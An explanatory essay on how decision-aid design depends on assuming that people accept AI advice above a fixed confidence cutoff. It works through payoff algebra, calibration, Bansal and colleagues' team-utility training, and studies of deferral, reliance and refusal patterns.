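# The assumption that people always accept confident AI advice, and how it affects the design of decision aids

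## Advice, confidence and who makes the decision

A decision aid is software that recommends an answer to a person, who then makes the final decision. Loan officers, doctors and judges all work with such systems. In some cases the law may forbid full automation, as Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) note in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* Many decision aids also show a number for how confident the system is in its answer. Some research on their design, including that paper, assumes that people follow a cutoff rule. Under this rule, they accept the recommendation whenever the number reaches a fixed value, and otherwise ignore the recommendation and decide alone. A designer who assumes this may build a different system from one who expects people to sometimes reject confident recommendations.

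A loan officer opens an application and sees "repay, 85% confident" on the screen. She can approve the loan based on that, or she can review the file herself. The 85% is the model confidence, the probability the system assigns to its recommendation being correct.

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches the model's accuracy, so that 85% of the borrowers marked "repay, 85% confident" do repay. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a grouping of the cases, requiring the confidence in an outcome to equal the average frequency of that outcome within each group. If the groups are very fine, a calibrated system gives each applicant's true probability of repaying, but if all applicants are in one group, it gives everyone the average. So if 85% of a bank's borrowers repay, a system that prints "repay, 85%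 confident" on every file can be perfectly calibrated without helping the bank tell one applicant from another.

The officer also has some sense of how likely she is to be right about this applicant, which is her self-confidence. People are typically not good at expressing their self-confidence in calibrated numbers.

The officer accepts a recommendation when she adopts it as her final decision. Over-reliance is accepting advice that made the decision worse, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that would have improved it. To weigh these errors against the officer's time, researchers use team utility, the average value of the final decisions after deductions for mistakes and human effort. In the scheme of Bansal and colleagues, a correct decision earns 1 point, and points are deducted for a wrong decision and for the effort of working the case oneself. Suppose a wrong decision loses 1 point,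 working a file loses half a point, and the officer is always right when she works a file herself. Working the file then earns 0.5 points. Accepting a recommendation with a calibrated confidence of 85% earns 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 points on average, so she does better to accept. At 75% confidence the two options tie, which is why 0.75 is the example cutoff below.

### Why a designer has to predict acceptance

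The value of the system depends on what the officer does, so this arithmetic alone doesn't give it. If she accepts every 85% recommendation, such files are worth 0.70 each. If she accepts half, they are worth 0.60 on average, and if she accepts none, they are worth 0.50, the same as before the bank bought the software.

Improvements to a system also help only where people accept its advice. One system might be better on files where its confidence is below 75%, and a rival better on files above that. If the officer works all the low-confidence files herself, the first system's advantage doesn't help the bank. Bansal and colleagues therefore train the model to do better where they expect people to accept its advice, even if it gets worse where they expect people to ignore it. They base this expectation on the cutoff rule, and their study had no human subjects. If the expectation is wrong, the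 method may make the model less accurate on cases where people do follow its advice.

In decision theory, information has value only if it can change what someone does. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) use this principle in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* to ask what a human opinion adds to a model's prediction, rather than what AI advice adds to a person's decision. They paired a chest X-ray model with five radiologists and examined the tenth of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most. Under a payoff scheme that penalized false alarms five times as heavily as missed findings, the radiologist's opinion had no estimated decision value in about 97% of those cases, because it could not change the best action. AI advice to a loan officer also has value only if it can change her decision, but she may not change it even when the advice gives her good reason to.

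### Three uses of a cutoff of 0.75

The phrase "use the AI above 0.75 and the human below" can mean quite different things in different papers, which may otherwise have little in common.

The assumption can be a prediction that the officer will accept every recommendation with at least 75% model confidence and work all the other files herself. Her acceptance curve, a graph of her acceptance rate (the share of recommendations she adopts) against model confidence, would then jump from 0 to 1 at 0.75. Anyone can test this by showing people recommendations at various confidence levels and counting how many they accept at each level. If officers accept only 60% of recommendations at 90% confidence, the prediction is false.

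The cutoff can also be a routing rule inside the bank's software. The system decides applications at or above 0.75 with no person involved, which is automation, and hands the rest to the officer, which is deferral. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) separates such a scheme into three parts: a rule for when to involve a person, a choice of what to show that person, and a formula for combining the two answers into a final one. Officers never see the automated files, so watching them could never refute the routing rule. One can only ask whether it is a good rule. If all errors are equally bad and human time is free, the best policy, as Nalisnick and colleagues set out, is to defer exactly when the person is more likely than the model to be right on that case. A fixed cutoff of 0.75 fits this policy if the officer is right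 75% of the time on every kind of file, but probably not if she is excellent on farm loans and poor on restaurant loans.

Bansal and colleagues distinguish their cutoff from the deferral in earlier literature, which they call "system-initiated", because in their setting the user decides when to take over.

The remaining use of the assumption is as an ideal rule for combining two finished judgements. The officer and the system each give an answer with a probability, and a formula picks the system's answer if its confidence is at least 0.75 and the officer's otherwise. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied every fixed rule of this type for yes-or-no questions, assuming that both parties are calibrated. They proved that unless a rule essentially always follows the same party, it will in some situations be less accurate than the worse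 of the two. This applies even to averaging and to following whoever is more confident.

This is surprising enough to deserve an example. Here are 150 invented loan files on which both parties are perfectly calibrated.

| Files | System | Officer | What happens | Correct under the 0.75 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | repay, 80% | repay, 80% | all repay | 80 |
| 20 | repay, 80% | default, 60% | all default | 0 |
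| 20 | default, 60% | repay, 80% | all default | 0 |
| 30 | default, 60% | default, 60% | 20 repay, 10 default | 10 |

The system and the officer each get 110 files right alone, but the combining rule gets 90. The system is right on 80 of the 100 files where it reports 80% confidence, but it is wrong on all 20 of those where the officer disagrees. Calibration describes each party's accuracy separately, so it doesn't establish who is more likely to be right when they disagree. The exception is when a calibrated party is 100% sure, because it is then right whatever the other party thinks.

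Combining human and machine judgements can still work well when the formula draws on data about both parties. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) fitted a regression to both sets of judgements, and the combination beat either party alone on two forecasting benchmarks. The method needed calibrated confidence and two parties who err on different cases. It also needed the formula's output to be the decision, a condition that is hard to meet if the user is a loan officer with authority to disagree.

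### When the person keeps the final say

Suppose a vendor shows that routing cases at a confidence cutoff of 0.75 would give 90% accuracy, and a bank therefore installs the system as an advice tool. The 90% figure no longer applies, for different reasons above and below the cutoff.

Above it, the officer can now overrule answers that the routing rule would have made final. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much accuracy this can lose. Its 545 participants judged whether emails were fraudulent or identified objects in noisy photographs, and for some of them software chose which items came with AI advice. The researchers then recalculated those participants' results as if the AI's answer had been final wherever advice appeared. Accuracy would have been 85% instead of 82% on the emails and 82% instead of 80% on the photographs, though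 the gap on the photographs could be chance. The losses were modest, but they arose on items that the software had picked because advice should help there.

The routing calculation usually assumes that a person who receives a case below the cutoff decides as if no AI existed. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments for up to three possible causes. On the conditions the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time with no AI, 50% when they saw the wrong predictions, and 55% when the system withheld those predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

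The difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant, but the type of error did change. Clinicians who saw the deferral message failed to give a needed treatment in 42% of cases, compared with 31% without any AI, while the rate of unneeded treatment stayed the same. Participants had to confirm beforehand that a deferral was not an opinion about the patient, but some may still have read it as a "no". The system also kept showing its predictions for other conditions, which may have drawn attention away from the diagnoses it left out. The study used written cases in an online survey, and clinicians might behave differently on a ward.

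A deferral message can also help. In the wildlife-conservation task of *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people became significantly more accurate when they learned that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. Together with the clinical result, this makes it hard to defend the assumption that people decide as if no AI existed when it defers. Gao and colleagues observe that many theoretical models still treat human answers as independent of how the advice appears.

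### Agreement, acceptance and good decisions

Testing the cutoff rule as a prediction requires a measure of how often people accept advice. The share of final decisions that match the advice can overstate acceptance, because it includes cases where the person would have reached the same answer anyway. Suppose the officer's final decision matches the system's on 85 of 100 files, but she would have given the same answer on 80 of those without it. The advice could only change her decision on the other 20 files, and she followed it on 5 of them, so her acceptance rate where the advice mattered is 25%.

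For this reason Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance only over cases where the person and the AI start out with different answers. Many studies do not have that information. Giacchetta and colleagues, for instance, count a participant as adhering to advice whenever the answer matches it, and report 85% for emails where the software chose to show the advice. Across the whole set of test emails, people with no help were right about 79% of the time. They may have done worse on the emails that the software picked, but the advice on those was usually correct, so some of that 85% would probably have occurred anyway. (Comparing this figure across groups who saw the same emails is still informative.)

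The straightforward remedy is to ask for the person's own answer before showing the advice. However, people may anchor on their first answer, and Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that in many real workplaces nobody writes one down. Asking first may also change people's behaviour as well as reveal it. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on predicting re-arrest, they found that participants who had answered first came closer to the ideal level of reliance on the AI. An alternative is to give the same cases to two groups, one with advice and one without, which shows the average effect but not who changed their mind.

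Even a clean acceptance rate is weak evidence of how good the decisions are. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example with ten yes-or-no decisions and an AI that is right on seven. A person who accepts exactly seven recommendations might accept the seven correct ones and overrule the three wrong ones, reaching 100% accuracy. Or she might accept all three wrong ones and overrule three correct ones, reaching only 40%. Accuracies of 60% and 80% are also possible at the same acceptance rate. The rate does set some limits, since someone who accepts fewer than four of the ten will be less accurate than the AI alone, whichever ones she accepts.

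Which advice people accept can matter much more than how often they accept it. Guo and colleagues separate these effects by comparing real people with an ideal decision-maker who has to accept the same share of advice but picks the best cases for it. They applied this to an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Participants accepted advice more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting advice on the wrong questions.

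The cutoff rule is a claim about which recommendations people accept. Suppose the loan officer above, with the same payoffs, has 60 files at 90% confidence and 40 at 55%. If she follows the cutoff rule, she accepts the recommendations on the 60 and decides the other 40 herself, for a total of 68 points. If she instead accepts 60% of the recommendations at each confidence level, her overall acceptance rate is the same but her total is about 51. Without the system she would have earned 50.

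## The cutoff rule and its premises

Bansal and colleagues derived the cutoff rule from payoffs, not from observations of people. They asked what a rational person would do if she trusted the model's confidence and wanted the highest expected score. Her score depends on three quantities: the probability a that she is right when she works a case herself, the amount λ deducted for that work, and the penalty β for a wrong decision. They set β to at least 1, so a wrong decision lowers her score at least as much as a correct one raises it.

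| | Decision is correct | Decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the recommendation | 1 | −β |
| Work the case alone | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

### From payoffs to a cutoff

Suppose the loan officer sees a recommendation with model confidence p. If she accepts it, she gains 1 with probability p and loses β with probability 1 − p. On average she earns

p − (1 − p)β = (1 + β)p − β.

If she works the file herself, the same sum applies with her own accuracy in place of p, minus the cost of the work:

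a − (1 − a)β − λ = (1 + β)a − β − λ.

She should accept when the first amount is at least as large as the second. The −β on each side cancels, and dividing by 1 + β leaves

p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β).

The right-hand side is the cutoff, c. For an officer who is right on 90% of files and loses 0.3 points per file to effort and 1 point per mistake, c = 0.9 − 0.3/2 = 0.75. At exactly 75% confidence, both actions earn her 0.5 points. The officer in the earlier examples, who was never wrong but lost half a point per file to effort, has the same cutoff.

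Because doing the work herself takes effort, the officer's cutoff is lower than her own accuracy. When she accepts a recommendation at 80% confidence, she takes a 20% risk of error, compared with 10% if she did the work herself. This is the right choice under these payoffs, but it means that a rational officer can make more mistakes with the system than without it. As the penalty for a mistake grows, the cutoff rises towards her own accuracy. With a penalty of 5 points, it is 0.85.

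### How the rule enters training

Developers usually train a classifier with log-loss, which penalizes the model on each training example according to how little probability it gave to the true outcome. Every example counts, including the ones where the model is unsure. Bansal and colleagues replace this with the team's expected utility, assuming that the user follows the cutoff rule. Here is what their objective awards for one loan that was in fact repaid, if the officer's cutoff is 0.75:

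| Probability the model gives to "repay" | What the officer sees | What she does | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | repay, 95% | accepts | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | repay, 80% | accepts | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | repay, 70% | works the file | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | default, 60% | works the file | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | default, 90% | accepts | −0.80 |

When the model's confidence is below the cutoff, it gets the same 0.50 whether it favors the right answer or the wrong one.

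A less accurate model can therefore be more useful to the team. Suppose one calibrated model assigns 90% confidence to 50 of 100 files and 70% to the other 50, so it is right on 80 files. A second calibrated model assigns 90% to 70 files and 50% to the other 30, so it is right on 78. If the officer accepts the 90% recommendations, earning 0.8 points each, and works the remaining files, earning 0.5 points each, the total is 65 points with the first model and 71 with the second.

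This trade-off arises only if the model is too limited to do well on every case. For example, a straight line drawn to separate good borrowers from bad ones will misclassify some of them, and the new objective lets the developer choose where those errors fall.

The flat stretch of the objective also made models harder to train. Training adjusts a model in small steps towards a better score, but below the cutoff a small step doesn't change the score. Models with random starting values had low confidence in most cases, so training didn't improve them. Bansal and colleagues had to start from a model they had already trained for accuracy.

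### What the rule takes for granted

Each premise leaves out something that people with decision aids may well do.

- The officer has only two actions: she adopts the recommendation as it stands, or ignores it and works the file. This rules out weighing the system's answer against her own, which Bansal and colleagues say it is natural to expect. It also rules out any influence from advice that she has seen and rejected.
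- She is equally accurate on every file. Suppose instead that she is right on 99% of farm loans and 81% of restaurant loans, which still averages 90% if the two are equally common. Her cutoff should then be 0.84 for farms and 0.66 for restaurants, and she should treat the same 80% recommendation differently in the two cases. The premise also excludes the possibility that files which confuse the model tend to confuse her too.
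- She believes the confidence number, and the number is calibrated. These can fail separately. If the model is right on only 70% of the files it marks 80%, an officer who believes it earns 0.4 points on each when she could have earned 0.5 by working them. If the model is calibrated but she doubts it, she works files that she should have accepted.
- She accepts every recommendation at or above the cutoff. This excludes the officer who overrules a 95% recommendation because something in the file bothers her, and also any variation between officers or between Monday and Friday.
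- She accepts none below it. This excludes the tired officer who approves a 60% recommendation to clear her desk. That would be a costly habit with a model trained in this way, since the training gave it no reason to be accurate there.

If the officer maximizes her expected score, the other premises imply that she always accepts the advice above the cutoff and never accepts it below. But people don't always do what would earn them the most, so this can be false even when the arithmetic is right. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) counts rationality among the "strong assumptions" behind this approach.

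A person can also depart from the rule for good reasons. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) explains that a cutoff is the best policy if the model's calibrated confidence is her only information. But people are usually kept in charge because they have information the model lacks. The paper proves that in infinitely many such situations, a rational person may be unable to find the best policy from the model's confidence and her own, even when the model is perfectly calibrated. The 150 loan files discussed earlier showed a similar problem.

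The payoff table hides a further premise, that a mistake costs the same whether the officer made it herself or accepted it from the system. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, argue that this is often untrue for those who decide whether to use a system. Their main example is a clinician who misses a cancer with AI help that she would have found alone. A review may conclude that she deferred to the machine, and a malpractice suit may follow. In their illustrative figures, the AI raises the value of the diagnoses themselves from 0.18 to 0.40, but once they add the cost of errors that reviewers blame on the AI, the total drops to 0.15, less than without it. (Those numbers are invented to show the mechanism. The authors also simulate users who follow the cutoff rule, as one of several ways to use the AI.)

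The same concern would raise the loan officer's cutoff. If she loses 1 point for her own mistake and 2 points for one she accepted from the system, she should accept only above about 83% confidence. Someone who expected a cutoff of 75% might call it under-reliance when she rejects recommendations made with 80% confidence. That would be fair from the bank's point of view if the bank loses the same amount either way, but she would be responding correctly to her own incentives.

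### Results with simulated users

Bansal and colleagues tested the method on six datasets. Two were synthetic. "Moons" is a standard dataset of two interlocking crescents, and they built "Scenario1" to show the effect. The other four covered German consumer credit, credit risk (from the scoring company FICO), re-arrest, and deaths in hospital (MIMIC). They trained a linear model and a small neural network on each dataset, first for accuracy and then for team utility. The simulated user had the same accuracy and payoffs as the officer in the earlier examples, who is never wrong when she works alone (a = 1, λ = 0.5, β = 1). The cutoff was therefore 0.75, and a user with no AI would have a utility of 0.500 on every dataset.

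They measured utility in two ways. Expected utility is the training objective, which gives partial credit according to the model's confidence in the true answer. Empirical utility counts what actually happened: an accepted recommendation earns 1 point if it was right and loses 1 if it was wrong. These are the averages for the linear model before and after retraining, over 50 random splits of the data:

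| Dataset | Accuracy | Expected utility | Empirical utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario1 | 0.858 → 0.693 | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |
| Moons | 0.885 → 0.865 | 0.687 → 0.766 | 0.790 → 0.784 |
| MIMIC | 0.881 → 0.877 | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| German credit | 0.754 → 0.739 | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| FICO | 0.729 → 0.482 | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| Re-arrest | 0.669 → 0.499 | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |

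(The paper's text gives 0.606 for the retrained model's expected utility on Scenario1, but its results table implies 0.626.)

Across both types of model, expected utility rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons and accuracy fell in 11, as the argument predicts. But empirical utility fell in 9 of the 12. The three increases were all on synthetic data, so the method lowered empirical utility in every comparison on real data. The simulated users followed the cutoff rule perfectly, so the declines can't be explained by users departing from it.

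Bansal and colleagues regard this as a known problem in machine learning, where a model improves on the score it trains on but gets worse on the one that matters. To check whether the training had got stuck, they cut each real dataset down to its two most informative features and searched exhaustively for the best linear model. Expected utility rose on all six datasets, but empirical utility still fell on five.

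At least part of the mismatch comes from how the objective assigns credit. Suppose a calibrated model reports 80% confidence on 100 files and is right on 80 of them. If the simulated user accepts them all, the actual result is 80 − 20 = 60 points, but the objective awards 0.6 for each right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one, for a total of 36. The model can raise its score to 50 by lowering its confidence to 60%, so that the user ignores it and works the files instead, but the actual result then drops from 60 to 50. The model can also report 100% on the same answers, which raises its score to 60 and changes nothing for the user. A calibrated 80% therefore scores worse than either alternative, although Bansal and colleagues write that expected utility encourages calibrated confidence.

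The neural network on the Moons data may be an example of the second kind of improvement. It was 100% accurate before and after retraining. Its expected utility rose from 0.944 to 0.993, but its empirical utility rose only from 0.989 to 0.995.

#### The model that learned to be unsure

On the FICO data, the retrained linear model had low confidence on every applicant. The simulated user therefore ignored its advice and decided every case alone, so both utilities were 0.500. The model's accuracy dropped to 48%, about chance, but this did no harm under the cutoff rule because the user never accepted its advice.

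Bansal and colleagues explain that the original model, though 73% accurate, had an expected utility of 0.487, below the 0.500 that people would earn alone. They take this as a sign that some tasks may be better done without an AI adviser. Such an analysis could reasonably reach that conclusion, but their own empirical figures do not support it here. Counted by actual outcomes, the original model earned 0.575 per file, so it was helping, and retraining removed that benefit. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in the re-arrest data, and it also appears with the neural networks on both datasets.

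The shift toward uncertain predictions also depended on the assumption that the user never makes mistakes. When the researchers lowered the user's accuracy to 80%, the cutoff fell to 0.55, and the linear model on the FICO data improved at high confidence instead of becoming uncertain. Its expected utility then rose by 0.133, compared with 0.013 with a perfect user. Raising the penalty for mistakes mostly reduced the gain. As the penalty went from 1 to 5, the gain fell from 0.066 to zero on the hospital data, though it grew on the German credit data.

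#### The authors' own reservations

Bansal and colleagues ask in their title whether the most accurate AI is the best teammate. They answer "No" in one version of the abstract and "not necessarily" in the AAAI conference's record. "Not necessarily" fits the results better, because they show by argument that the most accurate model can be the wrong choice, but their method did not find a model with better outcomes on real data.

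They also suggest two ways to relax their assumptions about the user. In the first, people accept a recommendation above the cutoff with some probability below 1, which a designer could estimate from past behaviour. The second replaces the confidence cutoff with whatever people have learned about a system's failures, as when a Tesla driver takes over from Autopilot in sun glare. They expect both extensions to make training harder, and they call for studies with human subjects to test whether the simple model of behaviour is good enough to produce gains in practice.

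Their strongest warning is about people who do follow the rule. Someone who stops thinking whenever the system is confident will miss the cases where it is confidently wrong, for instance because conditions have changed since training. They write that the policy "can be dangerous" in real settings, so they would not recommend the behaviour that their derivation depends on.

### Joining AI answers to human answers

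Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, used a cutoff to calculate how accurate a human-AI team would be. In their experiment, people looked at a photograph and the AI's label for it, along with its confidence and usually some explanation, and said whether the label was right. Afterwards the researchers computed the accuracy of a different arrangement, in which the AI's label stands automatically above a cutoff and people judge only the rest:

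team accuracy = (share above the cutoff × AI accuracy there) + (share below × human accuracy there).

With one of their classifiers and a cutoff of 50%, the AI handled 83% of the photographs of everyday objects and was right on 90.8% of them. People were right on 79.2% of the rest, which gives a team accuracy of 88.9%. Across four classifiers, team accuracy on everyday objects was on average 2.1 percentage points higher than the AI's accuracy alone. For bird species, which most participants couldn't tell apart, the difference was 0.02 points.

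The combined figure comes from a routing calculation, so like the vendor's 90% earlier, it doesn't apply to a tool that leaves people the final say. The participants also saw confident labels and could reject them, but the formula replaces all their judgements on those cases with the AI's.

The gain on everyday objects is also less certain than it appears. The AI's part of the formula came from about 42,000 ordinary photographs, while the human part came from an experiment in which the AI's label was wrong half the time by design. The experiment included 455 judgements of labels that ResNet-50, a standard classifier, had given with confidence below 45%, and 408 of those labels were wrong. People were right in 85% of these judgements, but answering "no" every time would have been right in 90%. With ordinary photographs, more of the low-confidence labels would be correct, and the experiment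 doesn't directly show how well people would judge that mixture.

### When a less accurate AI is the better partner

Evidence that doesn't depend on Bansal and colleagues' training method also supports their idea that accuracy isn't everything. *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) compares AIs by their metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the confidence carries no information, and 1 means perfect separation. Calibration doesn't guarantee a high AUC. For example, the system that prints "repay, 85% confident" on every file has an AUC of 0.5.

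Li and Steyvers' model has a switch point, the AI confidence at which the AI and the person are equally likely to be right. The final answer should be the person's below that point and the AI's above it. Bansal and colleagues' cutoff reduces to the same condition when there is no penalty for effort (λ = 0), since then c = a. But Li and Steyvers do not require the AI's stated confidence to be calibrated. If an AI is right 70% of the time when it reports 90%, a person with 70% accuracy should switch at 90%. Finding the switch point therefore requires knowing how accurate the AI is at each level of stated confidence, and Li and Steyvers assume this is known perfectly.

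To find the accuracy of the pair, let a be the person's accuracy, the same on every case, and θ the AI's. Let d be the distance between the AI's average confidence on right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. (They measure confidence as log-odds, where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), and assume that it follows a normal curve for each type of answer.) The combined accuracy is then

a[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)], where r = (logit(a) − logit(θ))/d − d/2.

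Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. The first bracket is the share of cases below the switch point, including both those where the AI is right and those where it is wrong. The person decides these cases and gets a fraction *a* of them right. The last term is the share of cases that are above the switch point and where the AI is right.

The formula produces what Li and Steyvers call inversions, where the less accurate AI makes the better partner. This can happen only if the person does better than guessing, because someone who is guessing should always follow the AI, and then only the AI's accuracy matters. Li and Steyvers checked the formula on 4,000 pairs assembled from existing data, in which people and image classifiers had labelled the same noisy pictures. Its predictions correlated at 0.92 with the accuracy they computed for the pairs. In that test, a statistical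 rule chose between the two answers, so no one received advice.

They then ran an experiment with 110 people, described in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025). Participants watched coloured dots move across a screen for three seconds and said which of four colours was most common. After answering, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence and could change their minds. Each person worked with one of five AIs for 100 rounds. Before seeing the advice, people were right 55% of the time on average. The table compares their final accuracy with the accuracy the formula gives for a person with a 55% chance of being right on every round.

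| AI accuracy | AUC of its confidence | Formula | People with this AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The inversion occurred with real people. Participants' final accuracy was 78% with an AI that was right only 55% of the time, no better than the participants alone. Final accuracy was between 67% and 73% with three other AIs that were right 66% of the time but had less informative confidence. The difference between the first AI and each of the other three was statistically significant.

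This is encouraging for designers who want to trade accuracy for more useful confidence, but the conditions were favourable. Participants learned the correct answer after every round, so they could work out how far to trust the AI's confidence, whereas a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. An AUC of 0.99 also makes good and bad advice unusually easy to tell apart. The sample was small too, with only 21 to 23 people per AI.

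The results don't establish that people followed a cutoff, either. Li and Steyvers describe their model as an upper bound because it assumes a person who uses all the information perfectly. They report final accuracy, not how often people accepted advice at each level of confidence. With the AI that had 66% accuracy and an AUC of 0.99, people reached 78% accuracy, while the formula gives 82%. Someone who randomly refused about one in six of the recommendations above the switch point would also reach 78%.

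## When refusals change the best design and when they only shrink the gain

If people refuse some confident advice, a designer who relies on the cutoff rule can make two mistakes. The designer may choose the right model but overstate its gain, which does harm only if someone pays more for the system than it is worth. Or the designer may rank the models wrongly and choose one that does worse with real people than another on offer, which does harm even if the system is free.

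Which mistake occurs depends more on the pattern of refusals than on their number. Simple algebra on Bansal and colleagues' payoffs shows this, with a few invented models as examples.

### What one recommendation is worth

Suppose the loan officer accepts a certain kind of recommendation with probability p, and such recommendations are right with probability q. The payoffs that set her cutoff c also imply that accepting earns her (1 + β)(q − c) points more on average than working the file, where β is the penalty for a mistake. She collects that difference only when she accepts, so the recommendation adds

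p(1 + β)(q − c)

to what she would earn alone.

The examples use the officer who is right on 90% of files, has a cutoff of 0.75 and earns 0.5 points per file when working alone. She loses 1 point for a mistake, so the formula becomes 2p(q − 0.75). Advice that is right 95% of the time adds 0.4 points per file if she always accepts it and 0.2 if she accepts it half the time.

A model's total value is the sum of its gains on each kind of file, weighted by how common that kind is and how often people accept the advice. The cutoff rule sets the acceptance rate to 1 at or above 75% confidence and to 0 below. If the true rates are lower by the same factor everywhere, every model's gain shrinks by that factor and their ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if the true rates are not proportional to the rule's.

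Like the cutoff rule, the formula assumes that the officer is equally accurate on every file and that advice she refuses has no effect on her. It also assumes that within each kind of file she is as likely to refuse correct advice as wrong advice.

### Refusing a fixed share of confident advice

Model A is 95% accurate on half the files and 70% accurate on the rest. Model B is 93% accurate on 70% of the files and 50% accurate on the rest. Both are calibrated, so the confidence the officer sees matches these percentages. A is right more often overall (82.5% against 80.1%), but B's confidence is above her cutoff on more files. The table shows her average points per file.

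| What the officer accepts | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above the cutoff, nothing below | 0.700 | 0.752 |
| 70% above the cutoff, nothing below | 0.640 | 0.676 |
| 70% above the cutoff, 50% below | 0.615 | 0.601 |
| 70% at every level of confidence | 0.605 | 0.571 |
| Everything | 0.650 | 0.602 |

The first row shows the cutoff rule. In the second row, the officer refuses 30% of the confident advice, regardless of which file it concerns. Both models lose 30% of their gain, and B is still better.

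In this second row, the case of occasional refusals, the best model stays the same if people accept all confident advice at the same rate, because that rate only rescales the part of the objective that depends on the model. The designer therefore has no reason to retrain the model, although Bansal and colleagues expect occasional refusals to make training harder.

The size of the gain still matters to whoever pays for the system. Suppose running it costs the equivalent of 0.2 points per file. Under the cutoff rule, model B adds 0.252 points, which covers the cost. At 70% acceptance it adds only 0.176, so the bank would be better off without it. The system is worth running only if the officer accepts at least 79% of the confident advice.

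Refusals can also change which model is the better choice when the models differ in cost. If B costs 0.04 points per file more than A, B is still the better choice under the cutoff rule, where its advantage before cost is 0.052. At 70% acceptance that advantage shrinks to 0.036, which is less than the extra cost, so A is better.

All this holds only if the officer accepts the same share of confident advice from both models. Amin and colleagues argue that acceptance depends on the model, because people lose trust in a model that contradicts them on cases they feel sure about. Suppose B does this more often than A, so the officer accepts 70% of A's confident recommendations but only 50% of B's. Then A adds 0.14 points per file and B adds 0.126, so the cutoff rule was wrong to pick B.

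The result also holds only for one-off decisions. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) shows that when each decision affects the next, even a uniform refusal rate can change which advice is best. For example, suppose a two-step plan earns 10 points if a person follows both steps, loses 10 if she follows only the first, and earns nothing if she refuses at the start. A one-step plan earns 4 points if she follows it. Someone who follows all advice should get the two-step plan. But for someone who follows each step 60% of the time, the two-step plan earns 1.2 points on average and the one-step plan earns 2.4.

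### Accepting advice below the cutoff

A is better than B in the last three rows of the table, where the officer also accepts some low-confidence advice. She loses points whenever she accepts advice that is less than 75% accurate, and she loses far more with B because its low-confidence advice is no more accurate than a coin toss.

Let h be her acceptance rate for advice above the cutoff and l her rate for advice below it. Model A adds 0.2h − 0.05l points per file, and model B adds 0.252h − 0.15l. Model A adds more when l is more than 52% of h. If she accepts 70% of the confident advice, the cutoff rule leads to the wrong model once she accepts more than about 36% of the rest.

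If she accepts the same share of advice at every level of confidence, the gain is 2p × (the model's average accuracy − 0.75). The most accurate model is therefore the best one, however often she accepts. This means that training for accuracy alone, the usual practice that Bansal and colleagues criticize, is right for people who ignore the confidence number. Their own objective is right for people who never accept advice below some confidence level and accept all of it, or a fixed share, above that level. Real people are probably somewhere between these two groups.

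There is some evidence that people often accept low-confidence advice. In one condition of *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two candidate answers to each question. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, they adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when the suggestion was right and 61% when it was wrong. Some of them may have reached the same answers anyway, and seeing two candidates isn't the same as seeing a confidence number. But the cutoff rule predicts that people would almost never accept advice like this.

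### When people have different cutoffs

An acceptance curve can rise smoothly even if nobody behaves randomly. Suppose each officer accepts a recommendation only when its confidence reaches her own cutoff, and the cutoffs are spread evenly from 50% to 100%. At 80% confidence, 60% of the officers accept. The group's acceptance curve is a straight line from 0 at 50% confidence to 1 at 100%.

A single officer who accepted 80%-confident advice at random 60% of the time would produce the same figure at that point. The two situations are equivalent for a designer who cares about average results, as long as all the officers have the same accuracy and costs.

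Amin and colleagues prove a similar result for cutoffs on self-confidence, where people take advice only if they are unsure enough of their own answer. A designer who knows how these cutoffs vary should weight each training case by the chance that a person's cutoff is above their self-confidence on that case. If the cutoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the weight is 1 minus the self-confidence.

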